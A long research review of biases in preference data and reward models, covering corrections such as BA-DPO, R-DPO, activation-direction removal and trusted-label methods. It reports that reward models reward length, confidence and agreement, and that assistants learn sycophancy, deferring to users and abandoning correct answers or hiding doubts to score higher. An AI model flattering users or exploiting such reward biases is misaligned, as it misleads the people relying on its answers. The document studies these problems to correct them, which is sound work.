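| After BA-DPO | 55% | 49% | 61% | 56% |

The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one 8 billion. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO had caused. Without the signatures, a reward model scored BA-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's. A third model, Mistral-7B, gave almost the same results.

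These votes came from the same formula that BA-DPO assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. A fifth of the pairs showed the same answer under two different names, which isolates the bias, but ordinary ratings rarely include such pairs.

The raters had similar gender biases but different racial biases. Of the three groups of 20, one strongly favoured Black-associated names (an average bias of 2.6), one favoured them moderately (1.1) and one leaned slightly the other way (−0.3). These average 1.13, but the votes on pairs that differed only in the name showed log-odds of just 0.70. A group's votes cannot exceed 100% however strong its bias, so the opposing group had a disproportionate effect on the total. BA-DPO's estimate of the shared bias settled at 0.62 to 0.68, and some of the bias it missed stayed in the policy, which is why the small model kept more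 of the racial bias than of the gender bias.

Estimating how far each rater's bias deviated from the shared bias estimate hardly changed the policy. The policy has no information about who cast each vote, so it can absorb only what the raters have in common. But the individual estimates were accurate. They correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases and predicted new votes as well as the true biases did. For the group of raters biased in the opposite direction, the shared estimate alone predicted new votes no better than chance.

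A company could use such estimates to find its most biased raters while they are still working. It would learn only how biased they are compared with their colleagues, since the level of bias that all the raters share remains unknown. Ferrara and colleagues advise treating the estimates as personal data.

They also tested the other anchor by retraining the small model's DPO policy towards a target of one half, using the policy's own answers and no votes. The offset from their formula lowered the rates only to 74% and 75%, but after calibration the rates reached 50% for women's names and 47% for Black-associated names.

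Those percentages are the probabilities that the policy gives to a fixed list of names. The signatures it writes can look quite different, because the usual way of generating text favours a few likely names. In one calibrated run, 69% of the signatures still had a Black woman's name. A developer who wants balanced output would have to check the output itself.

### Longer answers from real raters

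MultiPref, the dataset with 227 real raters, is a harder test because nobody knows how much of their preference for longer answers is bias. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of these increases.

To see whether that was the right amount, Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each policy predicted votes it had not trained on. A policy that has learned to favor longer answers should predict these raters best when one answer is much longer. Under DPO, the small model was right 13 percentage points more often on such pairs than on pairs whose answers were similar in length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to between zero and two points.

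A gap of zero does not prove that the correction stopped in the right place. If some long answers win on merit, a good policy might also predict those pairs better. Once its preference for length was removed, the small model predicted these raters' votes barely better than chance. In an earlier set of runs on the same data, DPO predicted 64% of votes when the lengths differed and 52% when they did not, while BA-DPO predicted about 52% in both cases.

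Using a separate bias estimate for each of the 227 raters, with no shared estimate, removed only 17% of the added length. Each estimate changes only when that rater's votes appear, so the estimates lag behind the policy.

The raters liked formatting such as headings and bullet points about as much as they liked length, with log-odds of 0.98 for formatting and 0.99 for length. Yet DPO barely changed how often the policy used formatting. The strength of a bias in the votes is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will change an assistant's behavior.

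### Other corrections for length

Earlier methods built the correction for length into DPO itself. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how much DPO can exaggerate a slight preference for longer answers. In Anthropic's ratings, the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but a model trained on them with DPO wrote answers about twice as long.

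Their remedy, R-DPO, adds α × (length of the chosen answer − length of the rejected one) inside the logistic function. If α is 0.005 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the formula adds 0.5. R-DPO works like BA-DPO with a bias that the developer sets in advance and grows with every extra token. Park and colleagues found that when answers had the same average length, GPT-4 preferred their model's answers to an ordinary DPO model's more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a different correction that made answers 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

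Ferrara and colleagues compared BA-DPO with R-DPO, SamPO and Group-DRO. DPO adds up a score over every token, so longer answers contribute more terms. SamPO samples tokens from the longer answer so that both answers contribute the same number. Group-DRO, which was designed for groups that differ, gives more weight to the group the model currently fits worst.

| Method | Tokens per answer, small model | Tokens per answer, larger model | Prediction gap, small model (points) | Prediction gap, larger model (points) |
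|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one shared number | 341 | 344 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 317 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 381 | 12.2 | 9.7 |

R-DPO shortened the answers most, but its gap turned negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as the policy having become biased toward short answers. With α at 0.02, its answers collapsed to 138 tokens. An α below 0.005 might have done as well as BA-DPO, so the comparison mainly shows that a fixed penalty needs careful tuning. SamPO produced longer answers than DPO with the small model and made no clear difference to length with the larger one.

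Group-DRO had almost no effect, and on the planted names it removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. If every group prefers long answers, shifting weight between groups does not remove that preference.

### Methods for raters who disagree

Another approach sorts raters into types and trains a policy for each. Ferrara and colleagues tried one such method, EM-DPO, on the planted names. It put at least 54 of the 60 raters into a single type, so it failed to find the three groups. The bias towards women's names, which all three groups shared, stayed about as strong as under DPO.

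As the Pell Grant example showed, disagreement can cause problems even when nobody is biased. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, yet DPO narrowly ranks medium first because two of the three types prefer it in a comparison with either alternative. An assistant trained this way would write medium summaries, which every type values at only 1.

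The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer included. In another example, DPO ranks a different answer first when the share of a third, unrelated answer in the data rises from 2% to 4%. This happens even with unlimited data, so collecting more votes would not help.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single assistant should maximise the average of what different types of rater want. A developer cannot work out this average from anonymous votes, but DPO can correct for part of the error if each vote comes with another vote by the same person. If every type has judged every pair of responses, a fully correct method exists, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree. To use the rest, the developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type.

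Since averaging leaves a shared bias in place, these methods and BA-DPO solve different problems, and a developer may need both.

### When the pressure moves to another attribute

BA-DPO removes only the biases that the developer declares, and a program must be able to detect the attribute each bias concerns in every answer. Agreement with the user would be harder to detect than length or a name.

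In one run with the planted names, Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race. The policy still chose Black-associated names 99% of the time, and only 28% of the shift towards women's names disappeared, compared with 89% when they declared both. Every name signals both race and gender, and the policy concentrated on the names of Black women, so the undeclared racial bias preserved much of the gender bias.

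A correction can also make another bias worse. When R-DPO collapsed to very short answers, 70% of them contained formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general risk. Length, confidence and formatting tend to occur together, and each is partly a sign of quality. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, training can still raise the score by increasing the others.

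They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an existing reward model and subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test without multiple-choice options, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty had none of these side effects.

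Their explanation is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it. This may be all that happened. The experiment shows that the penalty made the assistant briefer and more often wrong, but not that the assistant became more confident because the reward model scored confidence more highly.

The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, although rewarding brevity could favour it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, apparently because telling people that they are right takes less explanation.

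Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss all this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected reward model can have identical test results in four cases but lead to a different outcome in each: a clean success, a success with side effects, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection. The cases differ only in the reference policy that the developer starts from. Training moves the policy towards answers that the test set may hardly contain, so the test results do not reflect what happens on those answers.

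They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two or more reference policies. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias, and true quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Ferrara and colleagues, who published later, measured their policies' output but did not report confidence or sycophancy, so their length correction may also have caused a shift to another bias.

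### A small set of trusted judgements

If some raters are known to be unbiased, their votes can supply the missing number, which is how much the attribute is actually worth. In the example with raters A and B, suppose a trusted rater compares the same answers and chooses each equally often. The attribute is then worth nothing, and the biases are 1.5 and 0.5. If the trusted rater votes at log-odds of 1, the attribute is worth 1 and the biases are 0.5 and −0.5. If the answers differ only in the attribute, about 100 trusted votes would be enough to estimate the shared level to within roughly 0.4 either way, and 400 to within 0.2. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it to future work.

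*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on AI judges. It uses a small trusted set of human judgements to estimate the judge's error, then subtracts that error from the training loss. The same arithmetic works for votes. Suppose a judge model picks the longer answer in 72% of a large set of pairs. On the trusted set, the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, while people pick it in 55%. The judge's estimated error is 15 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 57%.

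In their method, DB-DPO, the judge also labels the trusted pairs. The developer computes the DPO loss on those pairs twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the human ones, and subtracts the difference from the loss on the large set. If a different model wrote the trusted answers, the method gives more weight to those that the large set's model would probably have written. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, the results came close to those of training only on clean labels.

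The weakness of this correction is that a small trusted set gives a noisy estimate, however many judge labels there are. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, deal with this by correcting only part of the error. At every training step they compute three gradients, meaning directions in which to adjust the model: one from the human labels on the trusted pairs, one from the AI labels on the same pairs, and one from the AI labels on the large set. They then combine them:

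update = a × (trusted pairs, human labels) + b × (large set, AI labels) + (1 − a − b) × (trusted pairs, AI labels)

With a = 1 the AI's bias cancels on average. With a smaller a, a share 1 − a of the bias remains, but the update is less noisy. When the large set is very large, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI's bias, S is the noise in the human labels' gradients that the AI labels cannot cancel, and n is the number of trusted pairs. If B² = 0.02 and S = 1, then a is 0.5 with 50 trusted pairs and 0.91 with 500. ABC-Align does not know these quantities and adjusts a and b from the data as it trains.

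In most of the experiments, Frankel and colleagues simulated AI labels by reversing correct labels at random, so the experiments tested careless mistakes more than bias. In one comparison, they used real reward models as the source of labels and trained a new reward model with human labels for 5% of the examples.

| Source of the AI labels | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy with human labels only | Accuracy with both kinds pooled | Accuracy with ABC-Align |
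|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every source, while simply pooling the labels made results worse when the source was poor. The labels in the last row agree with people only half the time, so they contain no information about which answer is better, yet adding them raised accuracy by five points. Some of the gain may come from steadier training rather than a better estimate of the bias. Accuracy was also higher with the second-best source than with the best one, and the table gives no margins of error.

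For ordinary raters, a developer could replace the AI labels with the raters' votes and use carefully checked judgements as the trusted set. Nobody would have to specify an attribute, because the comparison picks up any bias that appears in the trusted pairs, including one that nobody has thought of. The trusted pairs would have to resemble the rest, so the developer would need new ones as training changes the assistant's answers. The correction also treats the trusted judgements as correct. If the people who made them like agreeable answers as much as the ordinary raters do, the estimated bias towards agreement is zero, and the assistant learns the full bias.

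## Tests of reward models for length, confidence and flattery

A developer can also test the finished reward model before using its scores to train an assistant. The test shows which biases the model has learned from the ratings despite any attempt to clean them, while the developer can still correct the scores. A reward model will score any text, so a tester can change one feature of an answer and see how the score changes.

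### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (validating the user's view and echoing their wording). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote the answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the feature, so that any other changes typical of its editing should appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

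The reward models favoured the longer version 60% of the time, while people favoured it 34% of the time. They favoured the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose them about as often. The reward models favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people, who chose them about half the time. Three commercial language models, tested as judge models, chose the flattering answers in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs.

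For some features, the majority vote is an unreliable standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people voting at random would average 75%. The length pairs averaged 72% and the sycophancy pairs 74%, so part of the reward models' apparent error on these features is probably noise in the human votes. The vagueness pairs averaged 86%, but the three voters on those pairs were the researchers.

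### Raters or fitting

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, when only one answer had the feature in question, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight preferences in the ratings into strong ones.

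Their test cannot establish this, because it measures how often a reward model favours an answer but not by how much. A reward model that fitted the ratings perfectly, matching the 54.4% exactly, would score an answer with jargon 0.18 points higher than an otherwise identical answer without it. It would therefore pick the answer with jargon every time.

The opposite signs of the two correlations need another explanation. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary answers. Raters could have voted for the expertise while the reward model learned to score jargon highly, because too few of the rated pairs separated jargon from expertise. In that case, it would be hard to blame either the raters or the fitting.

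### Adding examples in which the feature loses

A developer can supply the missing pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, which stayed rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual examples per feature, in some cases mixed with a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

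| Feature | Change in how often reward models favour it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. However, the improvement was clear only for vagueness and jargon. The researchers attribute the results for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection. The added examples show the feature only in losing answers, so a reward model can learn that it is always a defect, and these reward models had not overrated lists or sycophancy to begin with.

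Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human majority as correct, and by that standard the sycophancy result is a failure. But people's liking for agreement is one of the biases a developer may want to remove, so a reward model that rewards flattery less than people do might be an improvement.

A fixed list of features will also miss some biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which found ten habits that the model rewarded but a strong judge model disfavored. These included triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to test for, and made-up quotations from named officials.

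He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, therefore train a language model to propose reasons why one answer scored higher than another. They check each reason by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. After the model was trained on the results of such checks, 38% to 48% of its proposed reasons passed both. They then add the suspicious behaviours to rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and report that this makes reward models harder to exploit. A person or model must still judge which reasons have nothing to do with quality.

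### Newer reward models that penalise length

Attempts to remove a preference for length can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. One was an older model from 2023, based on a network called DeBERTa. The other four were near the top of a public leaderboard, three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI.

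For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each of a set of school maths problems 100 times. They kept one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the wrong one, though the model may score the two correct versions differently.

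| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were similar in length, so its 84% reflects a bias toward long answers. The newer models score shorter answers higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias. R-DPO also overcorrected when its length penalty was too large. Some of the drop may be justified, though, because a small model wrote the long versions and could have added mistakes.

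The newer models penalise length on some tests but not on RewardBench 2, which covers a broad mix of requests. There, their scores still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, though some of the longer answers may have been better. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. The effect of length is easier to isolate on maths problems, because a tester can lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct. Padding an explanation of how divorce works is a less reliable test, because the extra detail might be useful.

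### Hedged answers

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model may score a correct answer higher without this opening, but it should still score the hedged correct answer above a wrong one. It should also score a wrong answer higher with the opening than without it.

The five reward models penalised hedging whether the answer was right or wrong. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9 for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. On maths questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer at most 6% of the time. An assistant trained on these scores would score higher by hiding its doubts.

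Raters probably contributed to this bias, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters distrust cautious answers. Lamparth and colleagues point to other evidence that raters dislike expressions of uncertainty.

### Removing a feature from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct these biases without retraining the reward model. Before scoring an answer, the model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations. In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of these activations. The correction has four steps.

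1. Run pairs that differ in the feature through the reward model, such as long and short versions of the same correct solution, and record the activations h for each answer.
2. Subtract the average for the short versions from the average for the long ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for length.
3. For each new answer, measure how far its activations extend along p, and subtract that part: h′ = h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, nothing along p remains.
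4. Calculate the score from h′ in the usual way.

Suppose a reward model deducts half a point for each unit along the length direction. A long answer at 4 units loses 2 points and a short one at 1 unit loses 0.5, which puts the long answer at a 1.5-point disadvantage. Removing the direction cancels both deductions. If the reward model instead added half a point per unit, the same step would cancel the long answer's 1.5-point advantage, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the bias favors long or short answers.

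In the maths test, this raised the newer models' accuracy on long correct solutions by 2 to 19 points and hardly changed their accuracy on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions fell from 84% to 47%, as expected for a model that had relied on length. Using a direction for hedging almost eliminated the average penalty of 22.6 points.

Before the hedging correction, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Afterwards, it scored the plain version higher 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. Its activations evidently held some information about its own reliability, which the bias had hidden.

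The strength α has to be chosen carefully for each reward model. Fein and colleagues also added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it got right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. A developer would need questions with known answers to find the right setting.

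The length correction lowered general accuracy only slightly on RewardBench 2, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy for the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

An older correction for length estimates how scores vary with length across all prompts together and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it on everyday requests, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. That result hid a failure among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers an assistant's training compares. Among these, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Fein and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.04.

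### Why agreement resists removal

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. On questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion, a wrong suggestion led it to favour the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline but started from different language models, ranged from 24% to 43%, so the ratings cannot be the only cause of the sycophancy.

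The researchers then looked for a direction that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and removed it. In 17 of 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the reward model accepted wrong suggestions less often. But in 18 of the 20, it also accepted correct suggestions less often on questions it had got wrong.

| Reward model and questions | Accepts a wrong suggestion, before and after | Accepts a correct suggestion, before and after |
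|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first row, the correction prevents about 20 errors per hundred cases where the reward model was right and the user wrong. It causes about 40 per hundred cases where the user was right and the reward model wrong. It would reduce errors overall only if the first kind of case were about twice as common as the second. In the last row, it increases errors in both kinds of case.

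To see why, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations. The classifiers could separate long answers from short ones almost perfectly in the four newer models. They were much worse at separating agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, so removing one also removes the other. A correction that doesn't rely on a single direction might still separate them.

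*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from changing the weights that turn activations into a score, which works much like removing a direction. The method learns an edit for each feature on a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy, and makes each edit as strong as possible within a fixed limit on lost accuracy. For each new set of answers, it applies the edits for the features that most affect their scores. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8, 18 and 7 points on three tests of bias.

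Liu and colleagues also trained assistants with an edited reward model. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge model, rated them less wordy and less sycophantic than assistants trained with the original, and about equal in quality. An assistant that had become reluctant to agree with anyone would also look less sycophantic, but the judge did not assess whether the assistants still accepted valid corrections, an ability that Fein and colleagues' method had damaged.

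## How a shared liking for agreement produces sycophancy, and what corrections do to it

The case for blaming raters for sycophancy comes mainly from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice by adding up the features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, roughly the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same ratings.

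Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the choice, though not always the best. The effect was small, since no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But a 56% chance corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, and training at s = 4 would multiply the odds of such an answer by 2.6. The estimate also depends on GPT-4's judgement of which answers were truthful. If GPT-4 missed some accurate answers, and users were often right, the formula would attribute part of accuracy's effect to agreement.

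A second experiment used 266 misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and five raters without internet access chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The raters mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

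These raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes probably came more from being persuaded than from wanting to hear their own views.

Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers had mixed effects. It made the assistant less likely to accept a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model made the assistant repeat users' mistakes more often and tailor its feedback more to what users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that earlier training contributed too.

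### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Later work supports that suspicion. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers had published a copy of each model from every stage of training, including pretraining on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training. The tests measured whether a model dropped a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or validated people too readily when giving advice. After fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

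Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model they tested did this straight after pretraining, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. The second is dropping an answer when the user objects. Most pretrained models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers after a bare objection, even among low-confidence answers, but released assistants dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers.

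Fine-tuning on examples had already introduced this second behaviour. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but every stage of training increased it in OLMo 2.

Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the influence of the user's claim outweighs the margin by which the model favored its original answer. Post-training made these margins two to twenty times as large. A released assistant can therefore change its answer less often than the pretrained model, even though the user's claim influences it just as much.

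In one case, preference training did greatly increase sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had users dispute correct answers to multiple-choice questions. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues measured a smaller rise for the same model, from 60.5% to 63.8%, but their test used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model was already giving in most of the time before DPO.

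Raters' liking for agreement does not explain the jump. Half of OLMo 3's preference data simply treated answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than answers from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. An AI judge helped choose the winners in most of the rest. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, the labels usually favoured the answer that corrected it. The endorsement won 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true.

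However, the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user who disputed a correct answer. Blank and colleagues found that DPO passed this difference on, although the data contained no examples of it. Training on just the pairs from these two models produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected responses were swapped.

These results do not rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 data relied heavily on AI models to choose the winning answers, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people choose. Yang and colleagues also point out that other AI models, which had gone through preference training, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so ratings may have influenced those examples indirectly. Still, the newer work shows that sycophancy has sources that no correction of human ratings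 would address.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a biased reward makes an assistant more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. For the ideal solution, which weights each answer by e^(s·r), Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / Z

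Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the reference policy's answers. The covariance is taken over the same answers and is positive if endorsements tend to have larger values of e^(s·r).

Suppose the reference policy endorses the belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every endorsement 1 point and every correction 0.5. The odds of an endorsement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training at s = 1 multiplies them by e^0.5, or 1.65, which raises the rate to 41%. At s = 4 the factor is e^2, or 7.4, and the rate is 76%. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every endorsement makes the two scores equal, so the rate stays at 30% for any value of s.

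The final rate also depends on the starting rate. With the same rewards and s = 4, a policy that starts out endorsing the belief 1% of the time ends up at 7%, and one that never endorses it stays at zero.

Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, can amplify even a tiny gap in scores. In the example, it returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With four answers, the endorsement rate is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The rate would be the same if endorsements scored only 0.01 more than corrections, because only the order of the scores matters.

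### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

When s is small, endorsement increases if endorsements score higher than corrections on average. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this gap in average scores equals the average log-odds of their votes on mixed pairs.

If the model fits imperfectly, the theorem guarantees an increase only when the average log-odds exceeds a safety margin. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's probabilities are off by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22.

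A majority of votes for endorsements does not guarantee a positive average. Suppose nine in ten endorsements are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth encourages something dangerous and wins 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of the votes overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the harmless ones and −4.6 for the dangerous one, so the average is

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.09

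Very weak training would therefore make endorsements slightly rarer, but stronger training makes them more common. At s = 1, the dangerous endorsements have almost disappeared but the harmless ones have become more common, and the total rises from 30% to 37%. In this example, the rule for weak training no longer holds once s exceeds about 0.1.

A few excellent corrections can cause the opposite reversal, where the endorsement rate rises and then falls as s increases. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, one correction in twenty scores 3, and the other corrections score 0. Starting from 30%, the endorsement rate rises to 37% at s = 1 but falls to 0.3% at s = 4, because the few high-scoring corrections dominate. A developer who knows only the average log-odds cannot predict either reversal.

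The theory also assumes that what a reward model learns from one prompt has no effect on its scores for another. Real models generalise across prompts, which is how OLMo 3 could become more sycophantic even though its mixed pairs favoured corrections.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a suggested answer or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. The supportive answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

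The reward favoured corrections on most prompts. However, the instructions may have changed the style of the answers, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested "Blue".

The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher and had another model write new answers. When they used the same reward model to choose the best of N answers, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A different result would have been surprising, because the same reward model had measured the gap and chosen the answers. They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

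These tests connect the reward to the assistant's behaviour, but they cannot connect the raters' votes to the reward because the researchers did not collect votes on the same mixed pairs.

### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters may favour endorsements because they like to see a user supported, even when they do not share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared false beliefs matter much, people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models than people who rate answers to somebody else's.

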